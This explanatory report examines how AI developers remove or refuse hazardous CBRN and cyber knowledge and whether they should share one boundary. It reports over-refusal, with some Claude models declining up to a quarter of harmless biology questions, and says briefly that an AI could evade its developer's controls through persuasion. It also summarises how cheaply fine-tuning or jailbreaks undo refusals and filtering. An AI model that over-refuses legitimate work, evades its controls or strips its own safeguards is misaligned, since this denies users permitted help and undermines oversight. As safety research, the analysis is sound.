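# Whether frontier AI developers should share one definition of hazardous knowledge

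## What a boundary of hazardous knowledge is

A boundary of hazardous knowledge is the line an AI developer draws between knowledge its model may have and knowledge the model should lack. The developers are companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which build the most capable ("frontier") large language models. These programs answer questions and write text after training on enormous collections of documents. The developers worry most about knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Little of this knowledge is easy to separate from ordinary science. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of data on pathogens, which lets a model support vaccine research but could also let it help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. (The Forum is an industry body of large AI developers, including Anthropic, Google,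 Microsoft and OpenAI.) Knowledge that serves both legitimate work and weapons is called dual-use knowledge.

Researchers have not settled how much a model's knowledge would improve a real attacker's chances. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test of which biology questions models refuse, cites a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory procedures with and without AI help. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit from AI, though there were signs that it helped with individual steps. So many participants in both groups failed to finish that the trial had limited power to detect an effect, and newer models have since overtaken the mid-2025 models it used. Despite this uncertainty, *BioTIER* reports that Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical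 training pursue already known kinds of biological weapon.

### How a model acquires knowledge, and where a developer can intervene

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer gathers text, much of it from the web, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to make its predictions slightly better. As the model gets better at predicting sentences in virology papers, its parameters come to encode some virology, even though nobody entered those facts individually.

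Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that pretraining gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately". One of their examples is GPT-2, an early language model. Researchers could draw basic French out of it, although it was trained on English documents that contained only occasional scraps of French. So a small amount of text, scattered through documents about something else, can be enough to teach a model a skill. In post-training, the next stage, the developer teaches the model to hold a conversation and follow instructions, which mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining.

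Developers can try to keep weapons knowledge out of a model by deleting documents from the training text before pretraining, which is called pretraining data filtering. They usually find these documents with keyword lists and classifiers (small models that score each document for hazardous content). According to the Frontier Model Forum, deleting everything dual-use would badly damage a model's value to science and medicine, and a model can still piece together a dangerous ability from documents that look harmless individually.

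After training a model, a developer can try unlearning, which means changing the model so that it loses particular knowledge. One widely used method retrains the model so that its internal activity moves towards random noise on hazardous text and stays the same on harmless text. The two kinds of text share vocabulary and chains of reasoning, so the method also damages the model's knowledge of neighbouring, harmless science. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this damage "concept bleeding". Unlearning is also easy to reverse. Rathi and Radford tried to restore medical ability to models that had lost it by various means. Among their largest models, the version whose training data they had filtered most finely needed 13 times as much retraining text to catch up as the unlearned version did.

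With an intermediate technique, a developer can steer the dangerous knowledge into a small, separate group of parameters during training and remove that group before release. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the main advantage is that one training run yields two models, and the developer can reserve the one with the dual-use ability for trusted users.

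The developer can also leave the knowledge in place and train the model to refuse. According to the Forum, current refusal training changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capability, and a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo it. Users can also bypass it with "jailbreaks", which are requests worded to avoid a refusal.

Finally, the developer can screen traffic with separate classifiers that read each question and answer and block the dangerous ones. The Forum says Anthropic's classifiers withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, but Rathi and Radford consider even these defences vulnerable to attacks that need few resources. Screening also depends on the developer running the model on its own servers, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the classifiers.

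### The removal boundary and the refusal boundary

Filtering and unlearning set a removal boundary, which covers the knowledge a developer keeps out of the model. Refusal training and screening set a refusal boundary, which covers the questions a deployed model declines to answer although it may contain the relevant knowledge. People often confuse the two because both can produce the same unhelpful reply.

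The boundary for removing knowledge from training data can differ from the boundary for refusing questions. Marshall and colleagues sort biology into three sets. The narrowest covers topics such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens, and they want developers both to exclude it from training data and to refuse questions about it from general users. The middle set covers topics such as general methods of virus engineering, which a model could learn and explain to verified scientists while refusing everyone else. The third set is by far the largest and includes harmless questions that merely sound risky, which they want models to always answer. Under this scheme, models would refuse ordinary users' questions about the first two sets, but developers would remove only the first from training data.

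The two also fail differently. A model whose hazardous knowledge has been removed may still answer questions about it. Rathi and Radford's models, after training on text stripped of medicine, said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. That error is harmless, but *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which proposes labelling hazardous knowledge inside a model instead of deleting it, warns that an unlearned model's wrong answers may still contain usable hazardous information. A removal boundary also limits only the knowledge that the model itself brings to a conversation. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had filtered material related to biological threats. The models lacked the knowledge when questioned without any supporting text, but performed well when given a passage that contained the answer.

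### Three forms of the same boundary

A boundary exists as a written definition, as the filter that applies it, and as the measured result in the finished model. An experiment at Anthropic shows how much these can differ. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a set of written rules on which CBRN content counts as harmful. They then built several classifiers to find such content and tested them on documents a language model had written for the purpose. The best classifier was a large model with the constitution in its instructions. Its F1 score was 0.96, where 1 means catching every harmful document and flagging no harmless ones. A much smaller model, trained on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

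The large model was too expensive to run over the whole training text, so Chen and colleagues used the small one, alone or with the large one as a second check. They then pretrained new models on the filtered text. The filter with the second check slightly increased weapons knowledge instead of reducing it. The classifier that best followed the written definition in tests therefore did worse in practice. They guess that real web documents differ from the artificial test documents, and that the definition of harm has nuances a model picks up better from examples than from instructions.

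Filtering with the small classifier alone reduced weapons knowledge. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where guessing earns 25%, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a loss of a third of the model's margin over guessing. Ordinary abilities did not drop significantly. The effect was modest, the model knew little to start with, and the result holds for only one setting of the filter. The classifier scores each document, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen cut-off. A different cut-off would have produced a different model from the same constitution and classifier.

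Rathi and Radford give a starker example. They tried to remove medical knowledge and keep biology, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models were too small to show any truly dangerous ability. One filter deleted whole documents and the other hid individual tokens. They then estimated how much computing power a model trained on unfiltered text would need to match each filtered model on medical text. For the largest models, it would need about 1/30 of the filtered model's computing power under document filtering, and less than 1/7,000 under token filtering. Their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence about a frontier model, but they show that two teams with the same target can end up with very different boundaries.

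In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five levels for data about pathogens, graded by what a biological AI model could learn from them. The lowest level, where the vast majority of biological data belongs, has no restrictions. The researchers call their examples preliminary and ask for further technical documents to turn the categories into objective classifications. Two developers could adopt such a scheme word for word and still release models that contain different knowledge, if they applied it with different filters to different training text.

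### Over-removal and under-removal

Over-removal means taking out harmless knowledge. Suppose a school biology textbook has a chapter on how vaccines prepare the immune system, and the chapter uses the word "pathogen", which is on the keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used. The stricter of their two filters removes any document with two or more listed terms from the training text, so one more listed word would be enough to delete the chapter. Under-removal means leaving dangerous knowledge in. It would happen if the same list missed a laboratory protocol for making a virus spread more easily because the protocol used abbreviations that aren't on the list.

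O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much, and their strict filter deleted 8.42% of pretraining documents. Their looser filter sent some of the flagged material to a classifier for a second check, which could keep the vaccine chapter in the data. They found no apparent loss of ability outside biology, but other experiments found losses within it. Chen and colleagues report that an overly aggressive CBRN filter does most of its damage to ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly lowered biology scores, even though they meant to preserve biology.

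A better filter can reduce both errors at once. With a given filter, moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other, so somebody has to choose where to put it. Marshall and colleagues describe the threshold of risk in biology as currently a gradient, with no solid line.

### What "cannot" has to cover

The position of the line matters more because developers rest safety claims on it. They increasingly make these claims in a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable, as used in nuclear energy and aviation. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version, the inability argument. In this argument, a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a catastrophe, and would still lack it if the developer published the model's files and lifted every restriction. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans,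 Buhl and colleagues, 2024) condenses the claim to "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". It contrasts this with a control argument, in which the system is incapable of X only while its safeguards hold.

The main task is to specify X. In Goemans and colleagues' template for cyberattacks, the developer first lists ways the model could cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. It then picks test tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones and shows that the model fails them. Clymer and colleagues add that the model must still fail after the developer has trained it specifically to succeed. Every step depends on where the developer drew its boundary. If one company's X covers only the acquisition of live pathogens and another's also covers virus engineering, both can truthfully state that their model "cannot help with biological weapons" while meaning different things.

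*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) illustrates an intrinsic argument with a system that is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used", and supports the claim with training that makes the system refuse. This seems a mistake, because a few examples can undo such training. A refusal boundary therefore cannot support a claim that covers modified systems.

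A removal boundary does better, within limits that the claim should state. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on some 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times what earlier post-training defences withstood. No defence they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied relevant documents with the question. A claim that a model "cannot" do something therefore has to specify whether the model is working from memory or with a search tool, and how much retraining it has undergone. Clymer and colleagues rate erasing facts as a weak to moderate safeguard, because an AI system could evade its developer's controls using general skills such as persuasion. They do allow that developing a biological weapon takes some specific facts, so removal is more promising in biology.

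### The question and the main arguments

Each developer currently draws a developer-specific boundary, a line for its own models. Developers could instead share a common boundary, or adopt a weaker version called a common floor, a minimum that every developer removes and to which each may add. Supporters of a shared line argue that it would make models more consistent. A person refused by one model can now try the next, and Marshall and colleagues warn of users who assemble from several models what no single model would give them. A definition written with outside scientists and public authorities could also claim a legitimacy that a company's internal rules lack, and auditors could hold different developers' models to the same standard. But nobody yet knows where the line belongs. Developers who draw it differently can learn from one another's mistakes, whereas an error in a shared definition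 would affect every model that used it. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers have good reasons to choose different safeguards, such as whether they release a model's files. Filtering can also remove viewpoints as well as weapons knowledge, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could exploit safety methods, and a single filter across the industry would be an attractive target for them. Any agreement on a common boundary would also have to comply with competition law, which restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.

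## How developers' boundaries differ today

How much a shared boundary would change depends on how much developers' current boundaries differ. Only a few developers have described in detail what they removed from their training data, and their measurements of the results are hard to compare. Refusal is easier to study because anyone can ask many models the same questions and count the refusals.

### What developers have removed

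The fullest account from a frontier developer describes an Anthropic experiment in which Chen and colleagues targeted all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Anthropic's staff decided what counted as harmful and tried several ways of expressing it. They tested a second constitution that covered a different aspect of CBRN. They also listed names that called for extra caution and scored documents by how densely those names appeared. Adding the list to their main classifier didn't consistently help, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the same material.

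For test documents, Anthropic's researchers relied on an outside definition of harmful knowledge. They had a version of Claude with no refusal training answer questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test that experts wrote as a proxy for weapons knowledge, and labelled the answers harmful. Claude's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions served as the harmless examples. The researchers also used WMDP to measure how much weapons knowledge the filtered models had lost, so in these tests "harmful" meant roughly "like an answer to a WMDP question". They did read samples of the real web text that their classifier flagged, and judged that it matched what they wanted to remove. They worked with medium-sized models and made no claim about the training data of any commercial Claude model.

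O'Brien and colleagues, a team from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, based their boundary on the same expert-built test, WMDP. They used only its biology section, whose topics include dual-use virology, bioterrorism and the engineering of viruses with pandemic potential, so their filter did not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The test comes with a collection of 24,453 biology papers and other documents that models should forget. The team had a language model, Llama 3.3, extract key terms from this collection, and these became the keyword list that determined which training documents stayed.

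The team called its target "biothreat proxy knowledge" because the questions cover material that is close to real weapons work but harmless to publish. Their results on retraining and on passages supplied with the question therefore apply to a proxy for weapons knowledge. The two filters are also not fully independent, because both teams checked their work against WMDP, and a mistake in its choice of biology would affect both.

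Developers of biological models can define what they exclude much more precisely. These models learn from genomes or protein sequences instead of prose, and databases label each sequence with its source organism, so a developer can exclude a whole branch of life by name. Even so, their choices differ. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the developers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants) but not those of viruses that infect bacteria. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model that anyone can download, excluded a large set of viral proteins. Tests showed that the model became much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but lost little ability on other proteins.

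To test the effects of such choices, the same study defined six exclusions, each contained in the one before. The widest covers all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms. The rest, in order, cover all viruses, viruses that infect eukaryotes, viruses that infect humans, viral pathogens of concern, and influenza A alone. The study trained new models, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with the four widest exclusions, but used only the two widest for the largest model.

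Removing every virus from the largest model's training data weakened its predictions about viral mutations unevenly. The average correlation between its predictions and 31 sets of laboratory measurements on viruses fell by 0.124. It fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the influenza family, although the filter had removed every influenza protein. Unfiltered models had learned retroviruses better than any other viral family, so they had the most accuracy to lose there. A developer could truthfully say that its model was not trained on influenza, but this would reveal very little about the model's abilities.

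The exclusion was also cheap to undo. Retraining the largest model on the missing sequences restored its performance for 47 to 79 US dollars of computing time. The same researchers estimate that one of the retraining attacks in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment would cost about 50 dollars. Ten thousand steps of retraining is a lot for a safeguard to withstand, but that much retraining costs little. Both figures assume that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to retrain a model, which is not true of every attacker.

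The most recent case is from October 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model whose files it promised to publish by 4 November. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training but kept its general coding skills. In the company's controlled tests of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. The filtered model still beat its predecessor, so the filter held back only part of the improvement.

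Moonshot AI's cuts may not have reached the original pretraining. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that they were made in mid-training, a later stage that uses more selective text, and in the simulated tasks on which the model practised. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, interprets the announcement to mean that the new model is built on the same base as the earlier Kimi K3. If that is right, the new model probably retains whatever K3 learned about hacking from its original training text.

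Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The other cases define the line by subject, but Moonshot's line depends on what rival models can already do. If another company advances that frontier with a more capable hacking model, Moonshot could leave more cyber capability in its next model without changing its policy.

### Whether large developers filter at all

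Researchers disagree about how common it is to filter dangerous knowledge out of training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* calls the practice widely used in production models, citing papers on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the training data for the open OLMo models, but does not list the subjects each of them excluded. In autumn 2026, however, one of the researchers on the *Deep Ignorance* project wrote that open-weight developers were only beginning to invest in filtering against dual-use abilities. They may disagree partly because "filtering" can also mean removing low-quality or offensive text, which a company can do thoroughly without removing any virology.

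An Anthropic employee who works on safeguards against misuse has explained publicly why the company does not rely on filtering training data to guard against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had little effect on the models' abilities. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and the employee expected that an effective filter would remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would be far less useful to scientists. Models also increasingly look things up, so gaps in their training matter less. Anthropic relies instead on screening classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new attack.

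This statement gives conclusions but no data. A member of the *Deep Ignorance* team replied that nobody could judge it without knowing how sophisticated Anthropic's filter was, which tests the company used, and whether it had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on nearby topics. In that team's experience, replacing flagged documents with general biology text repaired most of the damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. The objection is fair, but the two positions are closer than they sound, because *Deep Ignorance* is mainly about open-weight models, for which screening isn't an option.

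According to an unsourced claim in an online discussion, Anthropic filtered some CBRN data for Claude Opus 4 and still could not show that the model fell below the company's threshold for stricter safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues note that Anthropic applied those safeguards because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make CBRN weapons. This is consistent with the claim, but it would be equally consistent with Anthropic having filtered nothing.

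### What deployed models refuse

The best evidence on refusal is BioTIER, a test by Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions. Each went through three rounds of expert review, and the team kept only those on which the reviewers agreed. The questions follow the researchers' three sets, with 249 from the narrowest and most dangerous, 149 from the dual-use middle, and 144 from harmless biology. Sixty of the harmless questions are deliberately close to the boundary with dual-use biology, such as how to distinguish antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection.

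Each model's refuse score is the share of the 398 dangerous and dual-use questions that it declines, and its permit score is the share of the 144 harmless questions that it answers. The researchers put each question to each model ten times, each time in a single message and without tools. If the developer's own system blocked the exchange, they counted a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, and a vague reply about something related counted as a refusal. The three judges agreed about 96% of the time.

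BioTIER measures whether models refuse to answer, not what knowledge developers have removed from them. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that had lost its virology knowledge would score as permissive if it gave confident wrong answers, while a model that still had the knowledge would score as strict if it refused.

The refuse score also depends on a boundary that SecureBio drew with help from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RAND, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and experts at MIT. Several AI companies helped fund the work, and the researchers report that funders had no part in the design. The middle set includes a request for help revising a project proposal that a biosafety committee had flagged. A developer could reasonably decide to answer some of these questions for everyone. A model that refused all of the most dangerous questions and answered all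 of the middle set would score 249 out of 398, or about 63%. A score in the sixties may therefore reflect a different opinion about dual-use science as easily as a weak safeguard.

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. The table gives each developer's strictest model in its first run and, where they tested others, a more permissive one.

| Developer | Strictest model, refuse score | More permissive model, refuse score |
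|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 96.4% | Claude Sonnet 4, 28.1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.20, 80.2% | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, 77.3% |
| OpenAI | o3-pro, 76.1% | GPT-4 series, from about 11% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash, 54.3% | Gemini 2.5 series, from about 9% |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.2, 33.4% | |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 397B and Qwen3.7 Max, just above 30% | Qwen3 235B, below 30% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, below 30% | |
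| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B, below 30% | |
| Mistral | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, below 30% | DeepSeek V3.1, 5.6% |

Some of the spread comes from the age and size of the models, so refusal boundaries differ even within one developer. Google's refusal rates rose from around 10% to around 50% between model generations, and OpenAI's rose by a similar amount. In the same generation, OpenAI's full-size GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the questions and the smaller GPT-5 mini refused 46.9%. Anthropic applies its strict safeguards to its most capable models, and its small Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1%. The strictest open-weight model was OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, at 47.1%, but anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away.

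The strict models answered fewer harmless questions. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of them, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. These two rarely refused questions about ordinary biology, and their mistaken refusals were concentrated in questions near the boundary between harmless and hazardous knowledge.

The companies' own risk assessments do not predict well how often their models refuse BioTIER questions. Each developer has its own framework for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need special protection. OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry, while Google judged that Gemini 3.1 Pro fell below its critical level for CBRN but added safeguards as a precaution. By July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was refusing 73.5% of the questions, compared with 52.3% for GPT-5.5.

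### Stricter lines and different lines

Two developers' boundaries can differ because one refuses more than the other, or because they refuse different things. In the first case, the developers already agree on which questions are most dangerous, so a common boundary would require them to agree on how many to refuse. In the second, they would also have to agree on which questions are dangerous.

Marshall and colleagues found that models differ mostly in how strict they are overall. A stricter model tended to refuse nearly everything that a more permissive one did, plus more. In a statistical analysis of the refusal patterns, the overall tendency to refuse accounted for 61% of the variation between models.

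The next largest component, at 10%, was a difference in the kind of question refused. Claude models often refused conceptual questions as well as practical ones, whereas recent OpenAI and Google models concentrated their refusals on requests for practical help. Two xAI models also broke the general pattern, as the questions they refused overlapped less with those refused by models with similar scores.

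Only 10 of the 398 questions drew a refusal from every model in at least seven of ten attempts, and nine of those came from the most dangerous set. Only four drew a refusal from every model in all ten attempts. By the seven-in-ten threshold, and without any agreement among developers, the industry already refuses in common about 2.5% of the biology questions that SecureBio's specialists think it should refuse.

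The developers' models also shared a gap. Almost all of them failed on one theme in the most dangerous set, which the researchers leave unnamed for safety, and most answered every question on it. This theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the questions that the four strictest models, all Claude models, answered but should have refused. Separate boundaries let developers learn from one another's mistakes only if the mistakes differ, and here nearly all developers made the same one. They may have done so because they train on similar text and worry about similar threats, though the study did not investigate the cause.

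### Boundaries that move after release

A developer can change a refusal boundary without releasing a new model. Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first run, with the same questions and grading. Claude Opus 4.8's score for refusing dangerous questions barely moved (94.9% to 95.0%). Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. In the first run, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model's own replies. In the second, nearly all were blocks by Google's system, which suggests that Google had added a separate filter in front of an unchanged model. Gemini remained about as willing to answer harmless questions, since the permit scores of all four models stayed within about two points of the first run.

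SecureBio has since begun to run the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports results for the first month, 6 October to early November. Scores were steady for most models but not for Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7. On 29 October, Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the harmless questions, far below the lowest score in the original study. A week later it answered 56.7%, and its refuse score stayed near 99% throughout. A few days afterwards, Anthropic published a model card describing continuing work to reduce false alarms from its safety classifiers. Over the same month, Grok 4.7's refuse score fell from 88.5% to about 80%, and it answered slightly more of the harmless questions. SecureBio traced both changes to how often the companies' systems blocked an exchange.

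These shifts mean that any ranking of developers applies only to the time of testing. They also make it harder to hold companies to a shared definition, since a company could comply on the day of the test and loosen its filter the following month.

### How large the differences are

Models from different developers vary widely in how often they refuse biology questions. On the same questions, one model refused 5.6% of the time and another 96.4%, a gap of about 91 points, but that figure compares a current Claude with older and weaker systems. The July run is a fairer guide to how far leading developers disagree, because it tested one leading model from each of four companies on the same day. The gap there was 43 points, between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Some of it reflects disagreement about the dual-use middle set, and some probably reflects priorities. How much real danger the gap represents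 is unknown, because the test does not grade the answers and does not include jailbreaks, languages other than English, or long conversations, where a model that refuses nearly everything in a single message may eventually comply.

Nobody can quantify how much developers differ in what they remove. Anthropic's filter cut a model's above-chance accuracy on a CBRN test by a third. Moonshot's filter lowered a model's score by 9.5 points on a hacking test that Moonshot designed, and the developers of the biological models report other measures. The models differ in size by a factor of hundreds or more, and the unfiltered models used for comparison started with different levels of knowledge. Comparing these results shows which subjects each developer chose to exclude, but not whose boundary is tighter.

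The documented cases are also a poor sample of the industry. Two are experiments, two are specialised biological models, and only Moonshot's concerns a large commercial language model. The biggest developers' removal boundaries may differ greatly. Alternatively, several of these developers may remove almost nothing in biology and rely on refusal and screening. Their removal boundaries would then be nearly identical already, and a common one would require all of them to start doing something new.

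## What a common definition would contain and who could write it

Developers who wanted a common definition of hazardous knowledge would first have to decide how much to share. They could agree only on a list of worrying subjects, or they could also run the same filter over their training text. A group well suited to writing the list may not be suited to building the filter.

### Five degrees of sharing

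A published paper on mutations that help an animal virus infect human cells is a typical piece of dual-use knowledge. How developers treat it depends on how much they have agreed on.

The loosest arrangement is a shared list of risk areas that includes biological weapons and perhaps chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Each developer still decides which biology is dangerous, how to look for it and whether to do anything about it. The paper falls within a listed area, but the list doesn't determine how any developer treats it.

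A shared capability threshold describes what a model must be able to do before it needs special protection, such as helping a beginner build a working weapon. Developers still choose their own tests, judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, and pick the response, which could be removal, refusal or screening. The agreement concerns whole models, so nobody has to decide whether a particular paper is hazardous.

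If developers share a system for grading topics or data, a paper gets a grade, and the system may specify what each grade requires. Each developer still has to use its own classifier and cut-off to find documents of that grade among billions of web pages. It also has to decide what to do with a lecture or news report that describes the paper's findings.

Developers who share a test set agree on questions that a finished model should be unable to answer and on a highest acceptable score, but each chooses its own method. One developer could remove a hazardous paper from its training data, and another could train on it and try unlearning afterwards, provided both models score low enough. Unless the test comes with rules for running it, each developer also decides how hard to try to draw the answers out of its model and whether the model may search the web.

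A shared filter is the tightest arrangement. Every developer runs the same classifier with the same cut-off, so the filter keeps or removes the paper for all of them. Developers would still start from different collections of text, train models of different sizes and add their own exclusions.

The order is not strict, because two developers who share only a test set may release more similar models than two who share a detailed grading. A grading is applied to a model's training data and a test set to its outputs, and Anthropic's filtering experiment showed how much the two can differ.

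### How far the industry's own definitions go

The large developers have nearly reached the loosest degree of a common definition, a shared list of hazardous areas. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveyed the safety frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found growing agreement on three areas: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own against human intentions. Each framework covered at least two of these areas, but not every framework covered all three.

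A risk should be on the list if it goes beyond what existing tools make possible and has a credible route to severe, large-scale harm, which could be sudden or irreversible. There is no agreed threshold for "severe", however. The Forum mentions tens of billions of dollars of damage, and cites the UK's National Risk Register, which reserves "catastrophic" for more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds. Stephen Casper, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, uses a far lower threshold in a paper on AI-enabled terrorism, where he requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. He says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that some frontier AI laws use the same figures. An attack that killed 100 people would meet his threshold but, on deaths alone, not the British one.

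The same companies share a capability threshold, at least in outline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) identified one question behind all six frameworks, which is whether the model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift" and described it as an emerging consensus after discussions with people from universities, industry and government. The table compares the companies' wording as of May 2025.

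| Company | Who receives the help | Compared with what | What they could then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background, funding and up to a year | Online resources of 2023 | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons |
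| Google | An actor with few resources | Not stated in the threshold | Cause a mass-casualty event |
| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Research and tools currently available | Succeed at complex chemical and biological procedures |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor | Currently available tools and information | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
| OpenAI | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Create known biological or chemical threats |

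The companies agree about the danger but differ on much of what would decide a real case. Suppose a new model explains a laboratory technique that free models had begun to explain a year earlier. It gives a beginner substantial help compared with the tools of 2021, but almost none compared with the tools available today. OpenAI and Amazon could test the same model, get the same results and reach opposite verdicts under their own wording.

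Small increases can also add up unnoticed. If each of ten successive models raises a beginner's chance of success by one percentage point over the best tools then available, a company that compares each model with current tools finds a one-point increase every time, while a company that compares them with the first year's tools finds a ten-point increase by the end. The Forum calls this gradual increase "risk creep". However, comparisons with a fixed year become less meaningful as the world's other risks and defences change.

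All six companies also qualify the help with a word such as "significant" or "meaningful", and none gives a number. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that this leaves the decision to each developer's judgement and makes their safety results harder to compare.

The threshold gives developers little guidance on what to remove from a model. The Forum wants companies to use it mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards. It notes that information alone may not be enough for an attacker, who also needs a laboratory and materials. The closest it comes to describing content is a list of five abilities that suggest a model has crossed the threshold. Three involve helping someone acquire materials, design a weapon and release it, and a filter could plausibly target documents on those subjects. The other two are expert-level scientific reasoning about threats and the ability to carry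 out biological research independently. These are general skills that no developer could remove without ruining the model as a scientific tool.

Several companies have also reserved the right to relax their safeguards if their rivals do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another company has released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than that competitor. Google states that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic had a comparable clause in 2025. These clauses support the case for a common definition, since the Forum doubts that developers can hold to a fixed standard of risk when the rest of the industry has not accepted one.

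### Gradings, tests and filters

The most developed grading scheme comes from biologists. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) argue for controls on the data used to train biological AI models. Their biosecurity data levels run from 0 to 4, like laboratory safety levels, and each level adds access controls to those of the level below. Only about 1% of biological data would face restrictions, according to an estimate in *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Jassi Pannu, one of the scientists behind the scheme. The stricter keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* deleted about 8% of a general collection of documents, most of which had nothing to do with biology. The two shares measure different things, but they suggest that one can draw a line much more precisely around labelled data than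 around web text.

The levels govern who may obtain a dataset, not what a general language model learns from papers, textbooks and forums. The model's developer would still have to translate the levels into a filter for prose. The levels might also slow urgent research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia whose author admires the proposal, asks how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic, when researchers immediately needed data on a new human virus. The higher levels are meant to restrict data on dangerous human viruses. A workable grading therefore needs a fast procedure for lowering a grade, and somebody with the authority to use it.

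China's national standard for the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and prescribes both risk categories and checks on training data. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. Before collecting from a data source, developers must sample it and reject it if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. Companies share the list and the procedure, but each still builds its own filters. The standard regulates training data more extensively than anything Western companies have agreed on. But none of its five groups is devoted to weapons knowledge, so it shows how to regulate training data but gives little help in deciding what to remove.

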